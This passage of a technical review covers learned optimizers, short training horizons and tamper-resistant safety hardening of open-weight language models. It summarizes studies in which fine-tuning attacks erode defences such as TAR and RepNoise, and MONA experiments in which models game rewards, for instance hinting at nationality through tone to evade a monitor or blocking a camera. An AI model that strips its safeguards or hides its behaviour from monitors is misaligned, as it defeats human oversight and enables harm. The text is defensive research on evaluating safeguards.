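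A short horizon may still be a further weakness in methods that do simulate attacks. The table is also no basis for ranking the methods, because the attackers used different data, optimizers and amounts of training. A fairer experiment would add simulated attacks of several lengths to CIR, then test the resulting models and a filtered model against the same long attack. If longer simulations made little difference, that would suggest incomplete removal is the main problem.

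Filtering and CIR are also better suited to removing facts than behaviour. Developers can delete documents about a pathogen, but a tendency to deceive or to comply with harmful requests may draw on representations that occur throughout ordinary text. Sondej and Yang expect that removing such tendencies will require a more elaborate method for choosing what to change.

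## Experiments on learned optimizers and on behaviour that pays off late

Developers usually train a learned optimizer on much shorter runs than they later use it for, so researchers have had to measure what happens when it runs past the training length. Because the optimizer's parameters are settings, not starting weights, the results are only indirect evidence about hardened starting weights. Experiments in reinforcement learning raise the possibility that a short horizon can itself be a safety measure, because training can't reward a plan for benefits that come after the horizon ends.

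### Training an update rule

In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) replaced Adam's formula with a neural network of about 1,000 parameters. For each weight of the model being trained, the network receives the current gradient, running averages of past gradients, the weight's value and the step number. It outputs a direction and the logarithm of a learning rate, which together determine the update.

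Write $\eta$ for the parameters of this small network and $N$ for the length of the training run. The outer loop minimizes the average loss over the run,

$$\min_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}L_{\text{task}}\big(\phi_t(\eta)\big)\right].$$

Each evaluation of this objective requires a full training run, so developers use tiny models and short runs and hope the rule also works on larger models and longer runs.

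*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "learned optimizer" in a different sense, for a trained model that itself searches for plans to achieve an objective.

### Bias from short segments

Developers often save compute by cutting each run into successive segments and updating $\eta$ after each one, as Driss and colleagues did with their data-weighting rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) uses a similar sliding window to learn an update rule for reinforcement learning. Unlike a single short simulation, the segments together cover the whole run, but each segment's gradient leaves out the effect of $\eta$ on later segments.

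Metz and colleagues showed that this omission can reverse the direction of the gradient. They tuned only Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier trained for 10,000 steps, starting from a nearly optimal rate of 0.001. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the rate and the outer loss rose. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it raised the rate and reached a lower loss. Summed over the run, the gradients from short segments were anti-correlated with the true gradient, so simulating every part of a long run is not enough to remove short-horizon bias.

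Long segments led to the exploding derivatives described earlier. To control them, Metz and colleagues smoothed the outer loss and estimated its gradient with both backpropagation and evolution strategies, giving more weight to the less noisy estimate. The variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the evolution strategies estimate at the start of training, and about twenty orders of magnitude higher by the end.

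They also lengthened the segments from 50 to 10,000 steps over the first 5,000 outer updates. Without this schedule, optimizers trained on segments of 10 or 100 steps converged poorly, and those trained on 1,000-step segments varied widely between random seeds. The optimizer trained with the full method beat a carefully tuned Adam on most new tasks of the kind it had trained on.

### Persistent evolution strategies

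Plain evolution strategies change $\eta$ by a random amount $\varepsilon$, run the inner loop, and multiply the resulting loss by $\varepsilon$. The average of this product over many trials, divided by the variance $\sigma^2$ of $\varepsilon$, estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss. If a developer applies the method to one segment at a time, every trial starts the segment from the same weights, so the estimate omits how changing $\eta$ in earlier segments would have altered those weights.

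Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, correct this by carrying the random changes from one segment to the next:

1. Start $M$ copies of the inner run from the same weights, and give each copy a running total of zero.
2. Draw a new random change to $\eta$ for each copy, run the copy for one segment with the changed optimizer, and record the loss.
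3. Add the change to that copy's running total.
4. Multiply each copy's loss by its running total, average over the copies, and divide by $\sigma^2$.
5. Use the result to update $\eta$, then return to step 2 with each copy at the weights it has reached.

The gradient estimate for segment $k$ is

$$\hat g_k=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\varepsilon^{(i)}_1+\dots+\varepsilon^{(i)}_k\Big)L^{(i)}_k .$$

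The running total is necessary because the loss in segment $k$ depends on every change the copy has experienced so far.

For example, suppose a run has two segments and the optimizer has one parameter, with value $x_1$ in the first segment and $x_2$ in the second. The losses are $L_1=x_1$ and $L_2=x_2-3x_1$, so a higher value in the first segment raises the loss there but lowers the later loss by more. The optimizer uses the same value $x$ throughout, so the total loss is $-x$ and the true gradient is −1, which means the developer should raise $x$. Plain evolution strategies on separate segments miss the effect of $x_1$ on $L_2$ and give a gradient of $1+1=2$, so the developer would lower $x$.

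At $x=0$, with random changes of either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, the persistent method gives an estimate of −3 when the changes in the two segments have the same sign and +1 when they have opposite signs. The average is −1, which is correct, but the individual estimates are noisy.

The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss only if $\eta$ stays fixed during the run. In practice, $\eta$ is updated during the run, so each copy reaches its current weights partly under older values. Vicol and colleagues recommend small outer updates to limit the resulting error. The estimate can also become noisy. When they split a 10,000-character language-modelling sequence into more and more segments, the variance first fell and then grew linearly with the number of segments.

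One experiment used a problem with a single parameter whose gradient has the wrong sign over short segments. Truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps and needed about 100 to move the parameter in the right direction. Persistent evolution strategies with 1,000 copies nearly matched the exact gradient. Another experiment involved training a learned optimizer on 1,000-step runs with segments of only four steps. Persistent evolution strategies reached lower losses than plain evolution strategies on the same segments, and their results varied less between random starts.

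Another experiment used the learning-rate formula from Wu and colleagues' study, with runs of 5,000 steps. With segments of 10 or 100 steps, plain evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while the persistent version found the correct one. Short segments can therefore work for a long horizon if the gradient estimate includes effects that cross segment boundaries.

The method offers little help with hardening, because starting weights act only once and no new changes accumulate in later segments.

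### VeLO beyond its training lengths

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a much larger learned optimizer using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. It trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks they tested, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

The outer loop first trained VeLO on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then on runs of up to 200,000. VeLO's advantage over hand-designed optimizers shrank as test runs approached 200,000 steps, and shrank further beyond that. On one task, predicting the energies of crystals, it was far better than the tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, its results worsened both in absolute terms and relative to the baseline.

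Truncated gradients can't explain this decline, because Metz and colleagues simulated every training run to its end and estimated gradients of the final loss. A more likely cause is that VeLO was meta-trained on few or no runs of that length.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that the user also has to give VeLO the total number of steps in advance, which VeLO uses to estimate how much training remains. The loss drops sharply near the planned end. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of continuing past the planned end on 620 tasks, and letting the step count run on gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases. VeLO also performed poorly when it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, because all its own training runs had started from random weights.

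### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

More recent optimizers have worked on runs many times longer than their training runs. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used persistent evolution strategies with 50-step segments and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The training tasks were classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels, and training the optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours in total. The optimizer remained stable when training an image model for 50,000 steps and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW on that run. It also worked on a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

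| Optimizer | Run length in training | Run length in a later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Up to 200,000 steps | 200,000 steps or more | Worse than the tuned baseline on the crystal task |
| Celo2 | 100 to 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps | Better than tuned AdamW on an image model |
| Recombination of gradient history | 160 steps | 250,000 steps | Ahead of Adam on one small language model, level on another |

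The last row comes from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026). Its test runs were more than 1,500 times as long as its training runs, so an optimizer trained over a short horizon doesn't always fail soon after that horizon ends.

One reason may be that Celo2's outer loop learns only the update's direction and the relative sizes of its components. A normalization step fixes the overall size, and the user chooses the learning rate and its decay. The outer loop therefore can't lower the learning rate too early, which is the most familiar short-horizon mistake. Moudgil and colleagues say their 2025 optimizer, Celo, failed to generalize to large tasks because it also learned the schedule.

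Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, went further and trained an optimizer on the loss after a single step. The optimizer sets the perturbation strength for each block of a language model when estimating a gradient without backpropagation. Because of normalization, the user again sets the overall step size. Over whole fine-tuning runs, the optimizer reached a lower training loss than the strongest earlier method of this type in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. A very short horizon may be enough when the best settings change little during a run.

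*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) argues that starting every training run from random weights uses too much compute on early steps. Celo2's training, for example, samples run lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the first 100 steps get about as much training as steps 1,001 to 2,000 combined.

Their method, ELO, saves the weights at the lowest loss in a run and starts 80% of later runs from such a saved point. On its own, this made outer training unstable, so they had the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually removed that guidance. With a simple learned optimizer, the full method raised an image model's accuracy after 50,000 steps from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. The imitation accounts for part of the gain, but in a separate language-model test, adding the saved points to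 the imitation improved results further, and the benefit grew later in the run.

A hardening method can't use this remedy directly because each simulated attack has to start from the current released weights, which also rules out warm-starting.

### Safety terms in the outer objective

Developers could also train an optimizer to produce safer models. Safety training of a learned optimizer means adding a term to the outer objective for the safety of the models it trains:

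$$\min_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\Big[L_{\text{task}}\big(\phi_N(\eta)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}\big(\phi_N(\eta)\big)\Big].$$

No published experiments appear to do this and then check the models' safety on runs much longer than $N$. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) mentions a suggestion that learned optimizers could cause advanced AI systems to drift from their developers' intentions, but does not consider its own optimizer an immediate danger.

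The closest precedent is *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (2019), in which Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues rewarded an optimizer for producing image classifiers that could handle random noise. Those classifiers were also more robust than Adam-trained ones at noise levels outside the training range. When training included a broader set of corruptions, results improved on only half of the held-out corruption types. An outer objective can therefore influence a property of the trained model other than its ordinary loss, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts when training continues much longer.

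Theory and the learning-rate experiments suggest two ways a safety term might fail. If a model begins to exploit flaws in its reward only after 5,000 steps, and the outer loop stops at 2,000, the safety term won't measure the behaviour. If the behaviour begins at step 1,500, an optimizer could improve its safety score by slowing all learning, which would only postpone the problem. Leaving the learning rate to the user, as Celo2 does, would prevent the simplest form of this second failure. Testing these predictions would take an experiment with several values of $N$.

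### An outer loop that exposes hidden incentives

A longer horizon can also make behaviour worse. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can change the data they will receive later. A news recommender, for instance, can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive to cause this shift is hidden if training does not lead the system to act on it.

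Their clearest test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the reward for each combination of previous and current moves.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per move, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means that the agent is exploiting its influence on its own future.

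Agents given ordinary short-sighted training almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Although each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, large populations often ended up cooperating. This happened because an agent that had cooperated on the previous move tended to score better, so the outer loop copied it.

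A prediction task gave similar results. The most accurate prediction for each of two random numbers was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Adding the outer loop often led the learner to give up accuracy on the current step to make later predictions easier.

The longer horizon was only part of the explanation, since population-based training also failed when it selected agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's past and present moves. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, and so receives a higher reward. To separate the two causes, they replaced the outer loop with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and had it maximize the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.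 In a second control, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, to train an agent that ignored future rewards, with no outer loop. The agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because of the same correlation.

Moving agents between copies of the environment after each step largely solved the problem in both simple tests, because the benefit of each agent's investment went to the agent that replaced it. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training increased accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and faster, and changed the mix of users faster. The researchers designed the simulation to allow these changes, so the result shows that an outer loop can exploit them, but not how large the effect would be on a real platform.

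### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a short horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the sum of all later rewards. MONA trains it only on

$$r_i+q_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $q_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

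In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, which made the reward for the code easy to earn. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on held-out ones. MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that the reward for the code no longer influenced how the model learned to write tests. Its measured score was lower, but its code did better on the held-out tests.

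In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

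In the third experiment, a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the horizon. An agent earns one point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera then ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with another box, it can score twice. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

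The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. The model again learned to hint at nationality, even though it was still optimizing only one step, because the approval reflected the later outcome. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends the grid-world experiment, adds that a short horizon is not enough if a hack is rewarded immediately.

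Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose strategies humans can no longer evaluate reliably. They do not recommend it for current systems, because using it means giving up useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and ordinary monitoring can still catch most reward hacking.

### Neither reward nor penalty

A short-horizon objective neither rewards nor penalizes a behaviour for effects that occur after the horizon ends. Suppose a behaviour immediately reduces the measured reward by $c$, then changes it by $v$ after the short horizon ends. The behaviour contributes $-c$ to the short-horizon objective and $v-c$ to one long enough to include the later change.

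| Behaviour | Immediate cost | Later change in measured reward | Effect of a short horizon | Effect of a long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | +1 | Discourages it | Encourages it |
| Blocking the camera | None compared with other moves | +1 | None | Encourages it |
| A safeguard that collapses after step $K$ | None | Large loss | None | Discourages it |

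A short horizon suits MONA because training only has to leave out the later gain. The same horizon does not work for a developer who is hardening a model, because training has to account for the later loss in order to correct the safeguard's collapse. Whether a longer horizon is safer depends on how well the outer objective measures the late outcome. In the loan experiment, that measurement was flawed, and ordinary training over both steps encouraged the model to conceal what it was doing.

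Removing an incentive also doesn't remove a tendency the model already has. Krueger and colleagues note that a behaviour can still occur incidentally when nothing in training encourages it, and Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee that a MONA-trained model will never use a multi-step hack. Their main experiments tested whether training creates such hacks. If a model already had a tendency to use one before training, and doing so didn't reduce its immediate reward and the overseer didn't notice, one-step optimization would probably leave the tendency in place.

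## Independent tests of hardened models under longer fine-tuning

Most of the hardening results so far come from the developers of each defence, who chose the attacks themselves. Since late 2024, other researchers have attacked many of the same defences and found most of them much weaker than the original papers suggest. Some also tracked what happened as the attacker kept training, but none varied the simulated attack length, $K$, so their evidence about why the defences fail is indirect.

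### Repeated attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, by attacking the model weights their developers had released. TAR trains against 64-step simulated attacks. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise, without simulating an attack. Its developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

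The researchers first reran each original attack five times with the original software, letting the order of the training data vary between runs. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run against RepNoise left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate, but they came from a single ordering of the data.

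TAR's results varied just as widely. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts at each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's 70.5%. These reruns led to the discovery of the random-seed bug mentioned earlier. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so the defence's worst result matters more than its average.

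Averages over different attacks can mislead in the same way. The first version of the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variants of one approach on one dataset and only two were of the type that most clearly broke the defence. Qi and colleagues compare such evaluations with the certification of safes, which are typically rated to withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a language model would include the types of attack and the number of training steps.

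### Instability in the first few steps

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, the researchers plotted the attacker's loss during fine-tuning. The loss jumped sharply in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the oversized updates damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the questions. When they changed the attack to keep the early steps stable, most of the jump disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and every run recovered most of the lost accuracy.

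Short simulated attacks could easily produce this kind of protection. TAR's safety loss rewards an attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all tokens. A model that breaks in the first few steps and is still broken at step 64 therefore scores well, even if it retains the hazardous knowledge. Catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers is similar because the attack used in training stops working while other attacks still succeed.

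The instability may be a side effect of how TAR calculates its updates. Its first-order gradient contains no direct information about how to change the attacker's steps. But the outer loop raises the loss at points near the released weights, while another term keeps the model useful at the released weights. The loss surface between these points and the released weights could become very steep, which would make an attacker's first gradients large.

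These results do not prove that the short horizon caused the failures. The failures came within 1,000 steps, whereas the first TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000, and TAR's developers had already run the same attacks at the same length. The first reruns changed only the order of the data. The stabilized attack ran for no more steps than the others and began with smaller updates. A longer simulation might not have prevented the problem, because a model that breaks at step 5 and stays broken until step 1,000 would also satisfy a 1,000-step objective.

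### Recovery without the removed information

If a model has really lost some knowledge, fine-tuning on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the text its developers had used to preserve its other abilities, its accuracy on biosecurity questions largely recovered. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions.

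The TAR result contrasts with the developers' own test, in which fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on hazardous questions by only two percentage points. The two tests used different texts and training settings, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Either way, the recovered answers must have come mainly from information the model had kept.

In one case the information was accessible without any fine-tuning. An early release of the TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test, close to guessing. When the researchers changed the format of the questions and extracted answers from the model's free-form replies, it scored above 45%. A later release did not have this weakness, but it responded to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous.

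### Four templates for fifteen defences

Zloczower and colleagues tested a simpler change, in which the attacker trains for longer. They first sorted fifteen defences into four templates by what each adds to ordinary safety training.

| Template | What the added training protects | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Safe behaviour after a limited change to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
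| Information removal | Activations that carry little usable information about harmful text | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | A chosen property of the model after one or more attack steps | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling | A link that makes harmful learning damage ordinary abilities | SEAM, SDD |

They argue that each template assumes a limited attacker. A robust region extends only so far, and a simulated attack covers a finite number of steps. Information removal acts on the activations that the model has before release, and nothing maintains a coupling once the attacker starts changing the weights.

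Two of the templates overlap. Sharpness-aware unlearning counts as a robust-region defence, but it tests the region with a single gradient step, much as Booster does. The templates therefore don't fully separate defences with a short horizon from those with none.

### The same attack, continued

The researchers applied six of the defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each (Zephyr, Qwen3, Llama-2 and Llama-3.1):

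- Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations.
- VAA applies adversarial changes to the weights and concentrates on safety examples that the model forgot in a trial fine-tuning run.
- Sharpness-aware unlearning makes the forget loss flat around the released weights. The researchers adapted it from removing hazardous knowledge to preventing harmful answers.
- Booster limits the attacker's progress in one simulated step.
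- CTRAP trains the model to collapse after one simulated step.
- SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful fine-tuning should damage its ability to follow instructions.

TAR was not among them, and neither was any other defence that simulates more than one step.

Each attack fine-tuned a model for three passes over the same harmful examples. The researchers ran 72 attacks, one for each combination of six defences, four models and three learning rates, and compared them with attacks on undefended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's general ability and scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how useful its answers to 1,000 harmful prompts were to the person asking.

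All 72 models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. Even a rise of 0.022 counts as erosion by this measure, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

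In some runs, the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. In other runs, the attack damaged the model. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of damage, but on Zephyr general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

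The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. Its general ability was already low at release, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. A defence can therefore hold for more than 3,000 steps, at least when it removes much of the model's usefulness. VAA held less well on Qwen3, so the method alone doesn't explain its success on Zephyr.

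Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay harmful fine-tuning but do not prevent it. In most runs the delay seems to have been modest, because harmfulness rose during the first of the three passes, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The early measurements can't show exactly when protection ended, because the attack's settings were designed for the full run and a shorter attack might have succeeded sooner. The researchers also used only one random seed per run, which matters because the results for TAR and RepNoise varied so much.

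The study shows that resistance to a short attack is poor evidence of resistance to a longer one. It provides weaker evidence that short simulations caused the defences to erode, because Vaccine and SDD eroded along with Booster and CTRAP despite simulating no fine-tuning. Whatever its objective, almost any imperfect defence would probably get weaker as the attacker trained for longer.

### Tuned attacks and tuned defences

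An attacker can also search for better settings. *TamperBench* tested models against nine types of tampering, trying about 40 settings for most combinations of model and attack. It kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search sometimes selected models that complied with harmful requests but were too damaged to give useful answers.

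The benchmark includes seven defences, which were applied to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Only Booster and TAR simulate fine-tuning. With default settings, Booster and three of the defences that don't simulate fine-tuning left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 but left harmfulness after the attacks at 0.70 or more.

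The TAR model that its developers released did somewhat better. Its worst result across all attacks was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10%. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 0.24.

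The researchers then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, in case the default settings were at fault. The TAR version, which they call TAR-V, comes from another team's software and simulates one step of plain gradient descent instead of 64 steps of AdamW. They tuned both defences against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They then searched again for the best weakened and full attacks on each tuned model.

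Tuning helped in several cases against the weakened attack. With Booster, it reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. With TAR-V, it reduced harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every combination of defence and model, with or without tuning.

This result does not isolate the effect of attack length. Defences that simulate one step can handle the short attack but not the full one, which is consistent with a short horizon, but the weakened attack also contained much less harmful data. At the benchmark's usual batch size, 64 steps with 2% harmful data include only about 20 harmful examples. The search for the full attack also covered runs from 16 to 1,024 steps, so the attack it selected may not have been a long one. Isolating length would require testing short and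 long attacks with the same proportion of harmful data.

Even the success against the weakened attack doesn't fit a simple rule that protection lasts for about $K$ steps, because both defences simulate one step and the attack could take up to 64. When few of the examples are harmful, slightly reducing the attacker's early progress may be enough to protect the model for the whole run.

### Prolonged training on mostly harmless data

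Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, also tested longer attacks in a setting where companies fine-tune models on customers' data. They extended one attack from 20 passes over the data to 50 and 100, which correspond to about 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps with their dataset and batch size. The data consisted of 90% ordinary news classification and 10% harmful examples.

The harmful prompts in these runs followed a template that had not appeared in safety training. For comparison, the first column of the table gives results for undisguised prompts after 20 passes. Each figure is the share of harmful prompts that the attacked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct model answered harmfully.

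| Defence | Undisguised, 20 passes | Disguised, 20 passes | Disguised, 50 passes | Disguised, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 20.7% | 41.4% | 66.6% | 74.3% |
| RepNoise | 19.6% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Vaccine | 10.7% | 53.7% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Booster | 43.4% | 59.4% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| MetaDefense | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Every defence got worse with more training, which agrees with the results of Zloczower and colleagues. But the disguise often mattered more than the length of training. It raised the rate of harmful answers by 43 percentage points for Vaccine and 45 for RepNoise, while five times as much training added about 16 and 5 points. For plain safety training, the extra training mattered more, adding 33 points compared with 21 from the disguise.

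Booster is the only method in the table that simulates an attack, and it had already failed by the end of the shortest run, where it did worse than plain safety training. The longer runs therefore provide little evidence about when its one-step objective stopped being useful. The experiment also covers only one model and one task.

MetaDefense's own figures stayed low because it trains the model to classify prompts and partly written answers as harmful or harmless, and the software running the model stops the answer if either is classified as harmful. This can work for a company that runs the model itself, but a person who has downloaded the weights also controls the software and can remove the check.

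### Rival explanations for the failures

The best evidence that short simulations limit durability comes from developers' own experiments. TAR's protection tended to last longer as $K$ rose from 8 to 64, and PATCHER, which reuses one long simulated attack, improved as that attack was lengthened from 50 to 300 steps. The independent tests are compatible with this. According to a review by Stephen Casper and others that *TamperBench* cites, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. For a defence such as TAR, several hundred steps is several times $K$ but far fewer than an attacker can run.

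Other results are evidence against attack length as the main cause. Defences that simulate no attack also eroded, and on Llama-3.1 they ended up level with those that simulate one step. TAR's outcome after 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data, even with $K$ and $T$ unchanged. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models hardened with TAR and SEAM often failed without further training, which attack length cannot explain.

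Differences between simulated and real attack types explain more of TAR's failures. An attack with a stable start defeated the defence without adding steps, as did two attacks with unusually small steps in its developers' own tests. Adding a new type of attack to the simulation greatly improved resistance to that type while $K$ stayed at 64. The effect of disguised prompts on Vaccine and RepNoise also supports this explanation. However, protection still eroded when Zloczower and colleagues used the same ordinary harmful fine-tuning throughout, with no tricks aimed at particular defences.

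Some of the apparent mismatch in attack type could also be a result of the short horizon. An attack that starts with very small updates hardly changes the model within 64 steps, so a simulation that stops there gives the outer loop little training signal. To harden a model against such an attack, a developer might need a larger $K$ as well as a more varied set of attacks.

The outer loss also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues replaced a loss based on the attacker's cross-entropy with one based on entropy, the protection lasted through the whole simulated attack instead of only its first steps. But the entropy loss may also have contributed to the early instability. The choice of loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested ended with nearly the same results on Llama-3.1 despite having very different objectives, including refusal,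 collapse and irrelevant answers.

Recovery is possible because knowledge remains in the weights. The TAR model recovered after training on text without the removed information, and it scored higher with a different question format. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, whose training data was filtered to exclude the hazardous text, resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But remaining knowledge does not determine how long recovery takes. TAR became more durable with a larger $K$, although the method for removing knowledge had not changed, and VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low without trying to remove any knowledge. Defences that only train refusals leave the knowledge in place by design, so it is more useful to study what makes that knowledge harder to reach.

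Some defences may have failed because the testers didn't set them up well. Tuning made a large difference to Booster on Qwen3-8B against the weakened attack, and it usually reduced the loss of general ability too. A test of TAR-V, which simulates a single step, is also weak evidence about the original 64-step version. Zloczower and colleagues used the last checkpoint from training for Booster and CTRAP, but selected the settings of the other four defences for low harmfulness and good general ability.

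Those four eroded anyway, and Qi and colleagues broke TAR and RepNoise models that the developers themselves had released, so poor setup can't account for everything. Better tuning might still help more than the benchmark suggests, because its researchers chose each defence's settings by how well the model survived a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, not the full attack. That criterion is itself a short-horizon objective.
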